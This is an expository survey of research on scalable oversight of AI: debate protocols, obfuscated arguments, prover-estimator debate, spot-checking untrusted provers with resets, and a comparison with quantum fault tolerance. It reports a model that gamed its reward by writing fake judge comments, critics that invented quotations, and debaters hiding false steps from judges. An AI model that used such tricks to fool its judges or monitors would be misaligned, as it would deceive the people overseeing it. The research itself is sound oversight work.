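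Experiments with language models have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped in earlier studies when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without such a text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The paper also cites *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

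Those studies mostly tested finished models, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train one. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its most common trick was to add comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, which it did in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

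In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when fewer of the judge's eight votes went to the solution. The judge's ability to recognise correct solutions then stayed roughly steady for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

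These benefits depended on limiting criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Giving the solver a chance to reply improved the judge's decisions. Debate can therefore reduce reward hacking even when the judge is unreliable, but the critic did not learn the honest play that the theorem predicts for ideal conditions. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive errors to be harder to detect in subjective tasks than in mathematics, which has definite answers.

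Carro and colleagues tested people as well as language models. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the judges answered before and after reading a debate. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The models in this table had no beliefs added to their instructions:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
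|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, so the opposing arguments seem to have helped. But each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The results for models show a risk in using weaker AI systems as judges, since a debate can make such a judge less accurate.

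Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) examined the reliability of human judges more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They gave 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical technique such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, this shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the technique, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to confirm an effect for any single technique.

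Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also manipulated only one side at a time, and the effects might partly cancel out if both sides used such techniques. However, training debaters to win would reward whatever sways the judge, as when the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to write at length.

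## Debate between systems with limited computing power

The 2018 debate theorem assumes that the honest debater has enough computing power to find the flaw in any false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people debating physics questions often could not find such flaws. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debate to reach an answer.

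Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might make a vague statement and later give it whichever meaning was most convenient. To counter this with AI debaters, they let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and so does not know how the debate continued.

Researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know are wrong but in which neither can find the error. A dishonest debater could often build one.

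### Hiding one false step

To defend a false answer, a debater picks a related claim that sounds like part of an honest argument and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then argues that this claim is true and that it supports the answer, and defends each statement in the same way.

Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F, and A is a statement that, as far as either debater can tell, is equally likely to be true or false. Alice asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first is. Her opponent, Bob, knows that F is false and therefore that one of her assertions is wrong, but he can only guess which. Alice can split each assertion again using new statements like A, so that exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of 1,024 statements is false, so any one that the judge checks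 is almost certainly true.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly show that it has factors, but no known algorithm finds them in polynomial time. Alice could claim that the number has no factors. To support this, she could divide the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and assert for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false, and neither debater knows which.

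Recursive debate fails here because Bob has to choose which part to dispute. If he guesses, he has a 1% chance of picking the false part. Alice can then split that part into 100 smaller ones, so his chance of guessing right in both rounds is 1 in 10,000.

The judge cannot simply side with Bob when he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob can say the same when Alice gives a correct argument with 100 parts. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which the parts they check look fine. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could probably expose the trick in the factoring example, because the judge can understand that searching for factors is hard. They found nothing similar that would expose the trick in the physics debates.

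They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably reveal any flaw. This holds if the argument is short, or if it remains correct unless many parts are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

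### Writing out every step

A reader of the post suggested that the debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, in terms the judge can understand. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, works this way:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including the judgment a person would give wherever a step calls for one.
2. Bob checks the steps and either accepts them all or points to one that is wrong.
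3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it depends on human judgment.

Bob never has to guess, because each step is simple enough for him to check and he can check them all. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need little computation. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's running time grows in proportion to T log T, which is about 21 million operations for 1,048,576 steps, ignoring constants. The number of questions a person must answer doesn't depend on the length of the computation. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

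People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so in another version Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes". In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because she thinks 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find such a flaw.

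In this version, the number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how much the final result can change when human judgments shift slightly. If the result is one judgment picked at random from 1,000, K is about 1, because shifting every judgment by one percentage point shifts the result by one point. If the result is instead "yes" only when all 1,000 judgments are "yes", lowering the probability of each "yes" from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of a final "yes" from 100% to 37%, so K is at least 632. Even if K is 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, which is too many to be practical.

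The main drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could, in principle, check from beginning to end. If Alice has written a large program, she has to document how and why every piece works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person could judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

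Prover-estimator debate returns to splitting claims, so Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the part of recursive debate that obfuscated arguments exploit. Bob no longer has to find the false part, only to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice decides which part to pursue. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. In the version of July 2026, a debate works as follows:

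1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false parts.
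4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. Let v be 1 if the claim would be true given that combination and 0 otherwise, and let p be Bob's earlier probability for the claim. Alice's reward is v − p if she bet "too low", p − v if she bet "too high" and 0 if she bet "about right", multiplied by the stake for that round. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
5. Alice chooses one part, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
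6. In the last round, a person's judgment of the remaining claim replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 parts that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a probability of 0.99. Any part Alice picks is true with probability 0.99. If she bets that Bob's number is too low, she gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01, which averages to zero. Betting that it is too high also averages to zero, so Alice cannot expect to gain by challenging any of Bob's numbers.

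If the parts were independent, the probability that all 100 are true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Bob would then doubt the claim without having found anything wrong with it. But he knows that the claim is false. If he had given it a probability of 0 and then treated the parts as independent, Alice could profit by betting that 0 was too low. Step 3 lets him avoid this contradiction by saying that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be the false one. Every part then still has a probability of 0.99, but the claim has a probability of 0.

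### When the prover profits from honesty

The guarantees depend on how sensitive the claim is to errors about its parts. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each part is within ε of the truth, his probability for the claim is within ρε of the truth. A lower ρ is better because it puts a tighter limit on his error about the claim.

Suppose Alice claims that most of nine studies support a drug, and six of them do. The claim would be false only if at least two of those six were wrong. Bob could say that two of the six, chosen at random, are wrong. His probabilities would then be off by 1/3 for each of the six studies and by 1 for the claim, so ρ is 3. With many studies and the same two-thirds majority, ρ is about 4. For a claim that is true only if all 100 of its parts are true, ρ is 100.

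The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose ρ is 3 and Bob's probability for a true claim is 0.9 too low. To avoid contradicting himself, he must be off by at least 0.3 on one of the claim's parts, and then by at least 0.1 on a part of that part. Because the stakes triple each round, Bob loses as much if his lie is exposed late as if it is exposed immediately.

If the debate goes down d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things:

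- **Completeness:** If Alice knows the answer to every part and has a ρ-stable way of splitting the claims, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. Bob's computing power only has to exceed Alice's by a limited factor.

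With ρ = 3 and five levels, an honest Alice scores at least 1/729 per question. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her score to 0.8/729 plus η, so she does better by being honest if η is small enough. Soundness holds even when arguments are unstable, so instability does not make dishonesty the better strategy.

Soundness is averaged over a set of questions, so Alice might still lie about a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that her error rate is below 5ε when both debaters are close to equilibrium, but the conditions are strict. In the example with ρ = 3 and five levels, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires Alice to have stable arguments for all but about 1 in 73,000 questions. She must also know the answers to all the parts for all but about the same proportion of questions.

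The theorem covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a checker with access to human judgment could verify in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this class is much smaller than PSPACE, the class covered by the 2018 theorem. Within the smaller class, the guarantee for an honest Alice covers only questions whose claims she can split in a stable way into parts she can answer.

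The limit on Bob's computing power is also loose. It includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts in each split, because he must give a probability for every combination. For nine parts, five levels, ρ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the proof allows Bob more than 10²⁰ steps, ignoring constants. The full tree has only 9⁵ = 59,049 claims at the bottom, so checking them all would take fewer steps. With 100 parts, the factor alone is about 10⁹⁰. These are upper limits from the proof, and a trained estimator might need far less computation.

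The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find Bob's strategy. It starts with equal probabilities for every combination and adjusts them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which the debaters don't have. So although the proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, developers would have to find it by training.

### Why some correct arguments fail

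Suppose Alice's claim again requires 100 parts, but now all of them are true. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be the false one. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities if the claim were false. The dishonest Bob's probability is off by 1 for the claim but by only 0.01 for each part, so Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging a part in the last round.

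The judge therefore has little evidence for telling a true claim from a false one, because Alice's bet earns 0.01 if the claim is true and nothing on average if it is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject unstable arguments, including correct ones, because accepting them would also mean accepting false ones. Developers could set ρ to 100, but an honest Alice's guaranteed reward would then shrink by a factor of 100 with every level, and training would need about as many debates as there are parts to check.

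Mathematical proofs usually require every step to be correct, so they are typically unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, where a computer checks each step, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They argue that people should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments and fails if any one is wrong.

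In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes objected that this excludes any argument in which small errors add up, and that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. That post asked how to distinguish a correct but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, and a judge who rejects both has not distinguished them. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

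Much therefore depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. For the first version of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that honest debaters can do so if each basic claim has enough independent evidence, since a majority vote can then outweigh a few errors. But the judge would need reason to believe that the evidence is independent, because nine studies that rely on the same faulty dataset give no more support than one.

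### The error in the first version

The first version of prover-estimator debate, published in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the probability of each part given that earlier parts are true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and are now coauthors of the paper. The revised definition uses marginal probabilities, the overall probability of each part.

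The marginal probability that a part is true can differ greatly from its probability conditional on the earlier parts being true. Suppose Bob says that exactly one of 100 parts is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every part then has a marginal probability of 0.99. But if the first 98 parts are true, the 99th has a probability of 1/2, and if the first 99 are true, the last must be false. When all 100 parts are actually true, each of Bob's marginal probabilities is off by only 0.01, while his last conditional probability is off by 1.

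A condition limited to small errors in conditional probabilities would not cover this lie. Alice's reward for challenging a part depends on its marginal probability, so the proof has to limit how much a lie with small marginal errors can change the conclusion, which the revised definition does directly.

### Catching lies on every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bets with a simpler procedure. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the way the claim depends on its parts, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities he also calculates from the structure of the argument. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

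Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of nine studies support a drug, and names six that she says do. At least two of the six must not support it, so Bob has at least a 1/3 chance of finding one by picking at random. If each of five levels works like this, a single debate has at least a (1/3)⁵, or 1/243, chance of catching Alice. About 1,100 debates would catch her with 99% probability, whereas checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 59,049 judgments.

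Bob only has to know how the claim depends on its parts, not which parts are true. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's strategy has to suit Alice's. The guarantee also holds for each individual question, not just on average.

The new protocol still requires stable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method that splits claims in this way and treats human judgment as an oracle. If a claim is true only when all 100 of its separate parts are true, Bob and the judge together must consult the oracle at least 98 times to be right 99% of the time. Bob can use his own knowledge of human judgment, so a person need not answer every question.

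A better method would have to use more information about human judgment than its answers to individual questions. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted for this, but they do not rule out some weaker assumption.

### How little the judge has to read

Even if the debaters do most of the work, the judge's time is scarce. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the input and the debate a judge has to read.

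Suppose a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates, each with two inputs, can answer the question. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output does not follow from its inputs, and Bob gives the number of one such gate, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads this number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which is 23 bits in total.

The same method shortens any debate of the kind proposed in 2018. After the debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would have done, and Bob points to an error in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only logarithmically with the input length n. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no debate can reduce this number much below log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million-bit input.

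Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs only about 20 bits for an input of this size, but this estimate ignores constant factors. If the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, the method requires 63 bits, which is still very few.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether limited debaters can achieve the same. The number of bits is also an incomplete measure of human effort. A judge might need only a few bits to locate a disputed clause in a contract, but a long time to decide whether it is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort such judgments require as another open problem.

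### Training the debaters

The prover-estimator theorem assumes that Bob has access to the same abilities as Alice. In the discussion of the first version, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to make arguments that Bob cannot answer.

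Training also has to bring the debaters close to equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested this with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They used larger models in place of the human judge. They updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover's current strategy.

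The models did not learn to debate honestly. Either the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates became uninformative. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the training method, and argue that the models' small size is not the only cause. However, they tested only a small model, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward. The experiment shows that honest play does not emerge automatically, but it is weak evidence about what larger models would learn.

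Honest debaters could still have undesirable aims. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that several honest arguments may lead to the same correct verdict, and that a debater can choose among them to serve some other purpose.

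## Checking a single untrusted AI system

The debate theorems rely on one of the two debaters arguing for the correct answer. Rewarding the winner is meant to ensure this, but developers cannot be sure that training will work as intended, and two copies of the same model may share a hidden aim. Guan and colleagues point out that oversight matters most when developers do not know whether they can trust any model. Some researchers have therefore returned to interactive proofs with a single prover, where the verifier gets no help from a second one.

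### Why there is no general method

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no such method works efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle. The oracle's answers are random but fixed, so the only way to learn an answer is to ask. For every running time t, there is a computation of about t steps that a verifier cannot check by asking the oracle far fewer than t questions.

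The earlier example of a computation that reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd shows why. Suppose it asks a million questions and the number is even, but the prover claims that it is odd:

1. The prover picks one question at random and pretends that its answer is the opposite of the real one. With that change, the number would be odd.
2. The prover then does exactly what an honest prover would do if the changed answer were real.
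3. The verifier has to accept honest proofs, so it accepts this one too unless it happens to ask the oracle the changed question.
4. Nothing marks out the changed question. A verifier that asks 10,000 of the million questions misses it 99% of the time.

This prover does hardly any more work than an honest one, so limiting the prover's computing power does not help. Barbara and colleagues prove that a longer exchange of messages does not help either.

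The theorem rules out methods that work for every oracle, including oracles whose answers have no pattern. A method could still work if it assumes something about the computation or the oracle, and Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of assumption.

### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

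Suppose an AI system reports whether most of 10,000 product reviews are favourable, where the oracle is a person's judgment of each review. Only 4,500 are favourable, so the system must lie about at least 501 reviews, or just over 5%, to make the output "yes". If the verifier picks 60 reviews at random and asks a person about each, the chance of missing every lie is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Sixty checks would also be enough for a billion reviews if a wrong output still required lying about more than 5% of them.

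Spot-checking works only if the prover commits to its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of answers. Finding a second list with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so the prover cannot change an answer later.

The verifier must also check that the claimed output follows from the listed answers. Given those answers, the computation no longer needs an oracle, so the verifier can use a standard interactive proof.

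Chen and colleagues give four protocols:

| Assumption | Works against | Oracle questions the verifier asks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, all questions fixed in advance | Any prover | About 1/ε |
| Robust computation, d layers of questions that depend on earlier answers | Any prover | About d/ε |
| Robust computation, with cryptography | Provers with limited computing power | About 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Provers with limited computing power | 1 |

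The first two protocols save human judgments but less of the verifier's own time, which still grows with the total number of questions.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A computation is adaptive if earlier answers determine later questions. For example, someone reviewing a contract might ask whether a clause limits liability and, if it does, whether the limit is reasonable. A verifier can ask a person to check the answer to the second question. But whether it was the right question to ask depends on earlier answers, most of which the verifier has not checked.

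The prover could give another proof that the later question follows from the earlier answers. But a verifier that reads only a few of those answers can establish only that the question follows from some list of answers close to the true one. Many lists are close, so a cheating prover could use a different one for each question.

Chen and colleagues fix this with checksums. A checksum is a code calculated from longer data, like the last digit of a bank card number, which reveals most typing mistakes. The prover sends a checksum for each layer of answers at the start. Chen and colleagues choose the checksums so that no two lists close to the truth have the same one, which commits the prover to a single list. The checksums get longer as the number of questions grows. The cryptographic version does not need them because the fingerprint already commits the prover to one list.

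Adaptive computations are also less likely to be robust. If the first answer decides which questions come next, changing that one answer may change the output.

### Asking a polynomial one question

In the fourth protocol, the computation need not be robust, but the oracle's answers must come from a polynomial O of low degree. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(1), G(2), … are the questions and F(1), F(2), … are the answers. If the prover is honest, F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z. The verifier picks a random number u and asks the oracle for O(G(u)).

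If even one answer is false, F(z) and O(G(z)) are different polynomials. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 20, they agree at no more than about 20 million points. If there are 2¹²⁸ possible values of u, the check misses the false answer with a probability of at most about 6 × 10⁻³².

As in the proof of IP = PSPACE, a person usually could not answer the verifier's query at a random point. A database can be extended to a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the verifier would need a trusted party with the whole database to calculate it.

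### Resetting the model between questions

Developers can do something with an AI system that they cannot do with a person, which is to restore it to an earlier state. Guan and colleagues use this to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. In simplified form, their method works as follows:

1. The model works out its answers to all the oracle questions but does not send them.
2. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state and asks for one answer, such as number 17.
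3. The verifier restores the snapshot and asks for another, such as number 4,052.

Without the reset, the model could adjust its second answer to fit the first. After the reset, its answer can depend only on the snapshot and the current request, so it has exactly one answer to each request, as if it had written them all down beforehand. If those answers are true, a false output does not follow from them, and the proof about the rest of the computation fails. If enough of them are false for the output to follow, random checks will probably find a false one.

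The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere the reset does not reach. The snapshot must also include the source of any random numbers the model uses. If an agent can write files or message another copy of itself, those channels would also have to be blocked or reset. Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine.

Their theorem covers a robust computation with n input bits, m output bits and S logic gates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the costs are:

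- **Preparation:** the verifier processes the circuit once, in time proportional to n + m + S, and can reuse the result for other inputs.
- **Verifier:** each check then takes time proportional to n + m + 1/ε, and about 1/ε oracle questions.
- **Prover:** an honest prover's time is proportional to n + m + S, plus a term of about 1/ε.

A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. If ε is 5%, one run takes 36 human judgments. Thirteen runs bring the chance of error below one in a million and take 468 judgments in total.

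The method needs no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage because AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works if those results are correct.

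### What checking cost in an experiment

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier came from the 2018 debate experiment and predicts a handwritten digit from six pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of its predictions were a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

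| Views | Oracle questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time, relative to direct computation | Prover's time, relative to direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of oracle questions hardly changed because the computations were about equally robust at every size, with ε around 0.3. Checking became faster than computing at about seven million views. Guan and colleagues had calculated the classifier's guesses in advance, so each oracle question took only a table lookup. If each question required running a large model or asking a person, checking would become faster than computing at a much smaller size.

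However, the task did not need a prover. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. They also selected 50 images for which the result was not close. The prover was a program following the protocol, so the experiment measured the resources the protocol used but did not test whether anyone can completely reset a real AI agent. Restoring a large model also takes time that the theorem does not include.

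In a second experiment, they took an existing proof system for an ordinary computation and replaced its cryptographic commitments with resets. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast.

### Checking claims about private data

Sometimes the verifier should not see the data behind a claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and reports that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that a physician's judgment supports the report, but should not see the records. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the employer that the report has this support without revealing anything else.

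Chiesa and colleagues prove that such proofs do not exist for every computation that consults an oracle, even if checking is allowed to take much longer than the computation. They illustrate the proof with a drug company that claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test, but wants to keep the molecule's structure secret. Suppose there are 100 tests and 2¹⁰⁰ possible molecules, and each molecule has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. Then there is a 37% chance that no molecule passes them all.

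In that case, a dishonest company can pick a molecule at random, pretend it passed, and otherwise behave like an honest company. The verifier can detect the lie only by testing that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A verifier that reliably detects such lies must therefore learn the structure from honest companies too.

The result extends to debate. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one debater knows it, the opponent and the judge can pool what they learn, which puts them in the same position as a single verifier.

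Chiesa and colleagues avoid the impossibility by having the oracle sign its answers. If the laboratory digitally signs each test result, the company can use standard cryptography to prove that it holds signed passing results without revealing the molecule. The method works for every computation that uses an oracle, requires neither an honest opponent nor robustness, and makes checking fast. But the verifier must trust the signer. If the oracle is a person, that person must judge and sign every answer the computation uses, so the method does not reduce the human judgment needed.

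### When human judgment is robust enough

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment because people make mistakes, so an output that depends on a few of their answers is not very meaningful. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

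Redundancy does not help with every task. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its clauses are fair, and one is not. If an AI system reports how 11 people would judge each clause, it can hide the unfair one by misreporting a majority of the answers about it, which is only 6 of the 110,000 answers. Finding one of those lies with 95% probability would take more than 40,000 random checks, while one person could judge every clause with 10,000 judgments. Asking more people about each clause would not help, because the total number of answers would grow as fast as the number of lies required. Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem with claims that are false if any one part is false.

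Close results are not robust either. If 4,990 of the 10,000 reviews were favourable, 11 lies could change the output. The verifier therefore needs reason to believe the result is not close before it can rely on 60 checks.

Robustness partly protects against human error as well as lies. The output is still correct if people's mistakes and the system's lies together affect no more than a fraction ε of the answers. Systematic mistakes can easily exceed that limit. Suppose 800 of the unfavourable reviews are sarcastic. People who took them literally would count 5,300 favourable reviews instead of 4,500. A system that reported "most are favourable" would be predicting human judgment correctly, so it would pass every check. Asking more people would not help if they all missed the sarcasm.

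Hilton and Irving (2025) discuss how to make debate less vulnerable to systematic human errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, including a protocol for a person who is wrong on a fraction ε of questions. They also ask which questions that fraction should be measured on, which matters because people might misjudge 1% of ordinary reviews but half of those that an AI system wrote to mislead them. An error rate measured on ordinary material is therefore weak evidence of the error rate on material the system produces.

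The single-prover protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. No such description exists for a task that nobody knows how to do, and Chen and colleagues list this case as an open problem.

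## Whether any oversight result matches the quantum threshold theorem

Every method of overseeing AI depends on parts that sometimes fail, such as debaters that lie and people who misjudge. Quantum computers also have unreliable parts, but in the 1990s physicists and computer scientists proved that such computers can still work.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1. Contact with the surroundings disturbs the qubits, and the gates (basic operations) on them are never exact. Some scientists thought these errors would ruin any long computation. Aharonov and Ben-Or mention two reasons for this doubt in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*: quantum states vary continuously, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, which seemed to rule out keeping backup copies.

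Peter Shor and others then found codes that protect a qubit by spreading its information over several qubits. According to Preskill's *Reliable quantum computers* (1998), Shor showed in May 1996 how to compute with information encoded this way. But his scheme required lower error rates for longer computations, a requirement that Aharonov and Ben-Or call physically unrealistic.

Three groups independently removed this requirement by proving the threshold theorem: Aharonov and Ben-Or; Alexei Kitaev; and Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, in *Resilient Quantum Computation*. In the informal version in IBM Quantum's *Threshold theorem*, a noisy computer can accurately run a circuit with any number N of gates if the probability of an error at each place in the noisy circuit is below a fixed threshold p_th. The noisy circuit needs on the order of N(log N)ᶜ gates, where c is a constant.

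John von Neumann proved a similar theorem for ordinary computers in 1956. nLab's *error threshold theorem* (2025) notes that people rarely discuss that version now because digital hardware has become almost free of errors.

### How repeated encoding works

The Steane code encodes one qubit in a block of seven and can correct any single error in the block. An encoded gate therefore fails only if at least two errors hit the same block. If errors occur independently with probability p, the chance of this is at most Cp², where C depends on the code and the design of the gates but not on the length of the computation. Encoding helps if Cp² is less than p, so the threshold is p_th = 1/C.

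Engineers can then treat the encoded circuit as an ordinary circuit and encode it again. After k levels, the error rate is at most

p_th(p/p_th)^(2ᵏ).

If the threshold is 0.01, this formula gives:

| Levels of encoding | Starting error rate 0.001 | Starting error rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | No useful limit |

Above the threshold, encoding can make matters worse, because the larger circuit has more places where errors can occur.

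Below the threshold, extra reliability requires little extra overhead. Suppose each level of encoding makes the circuit 100 times larger, and three levels keep the failure probability of a computation of 10⁸ gates to at most 1%. Four levels then achieve the same bound for 10¹⁶ gates, so squaring the length of the computation multiplies the overhead by only another factor of 100.

The theorem also assumes a noise model, which describes how errors occur together. Knill and colleagues assume that the probability of errors at any k given places is at most pᵏ. Aharonov and Ben-Or allow errors to be correlated if the correlation fades exponentially with distance in space and time. Some designs violate such assumptions. For example, every two-qubit operation in an ion-trap computer uses the same shared component. Knill and colleagues note that engineers must reliably clear leftover information from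 it between operations.

### Six criteria

The theorem has six features that a comparable result in alignment would need:

1. Success has a definition in advance. The noisy computer must produce the results that an ideal one would.
2. The main assumption is about components, and engineers can measure it. They can test individual gates before they build a large machine.
3. Reliability holds at any scale. The threshold does not depend on N, whereas Shor's scheme needed better gates for longer computations.
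4. The overhead is modest. It grows as a power of log N.
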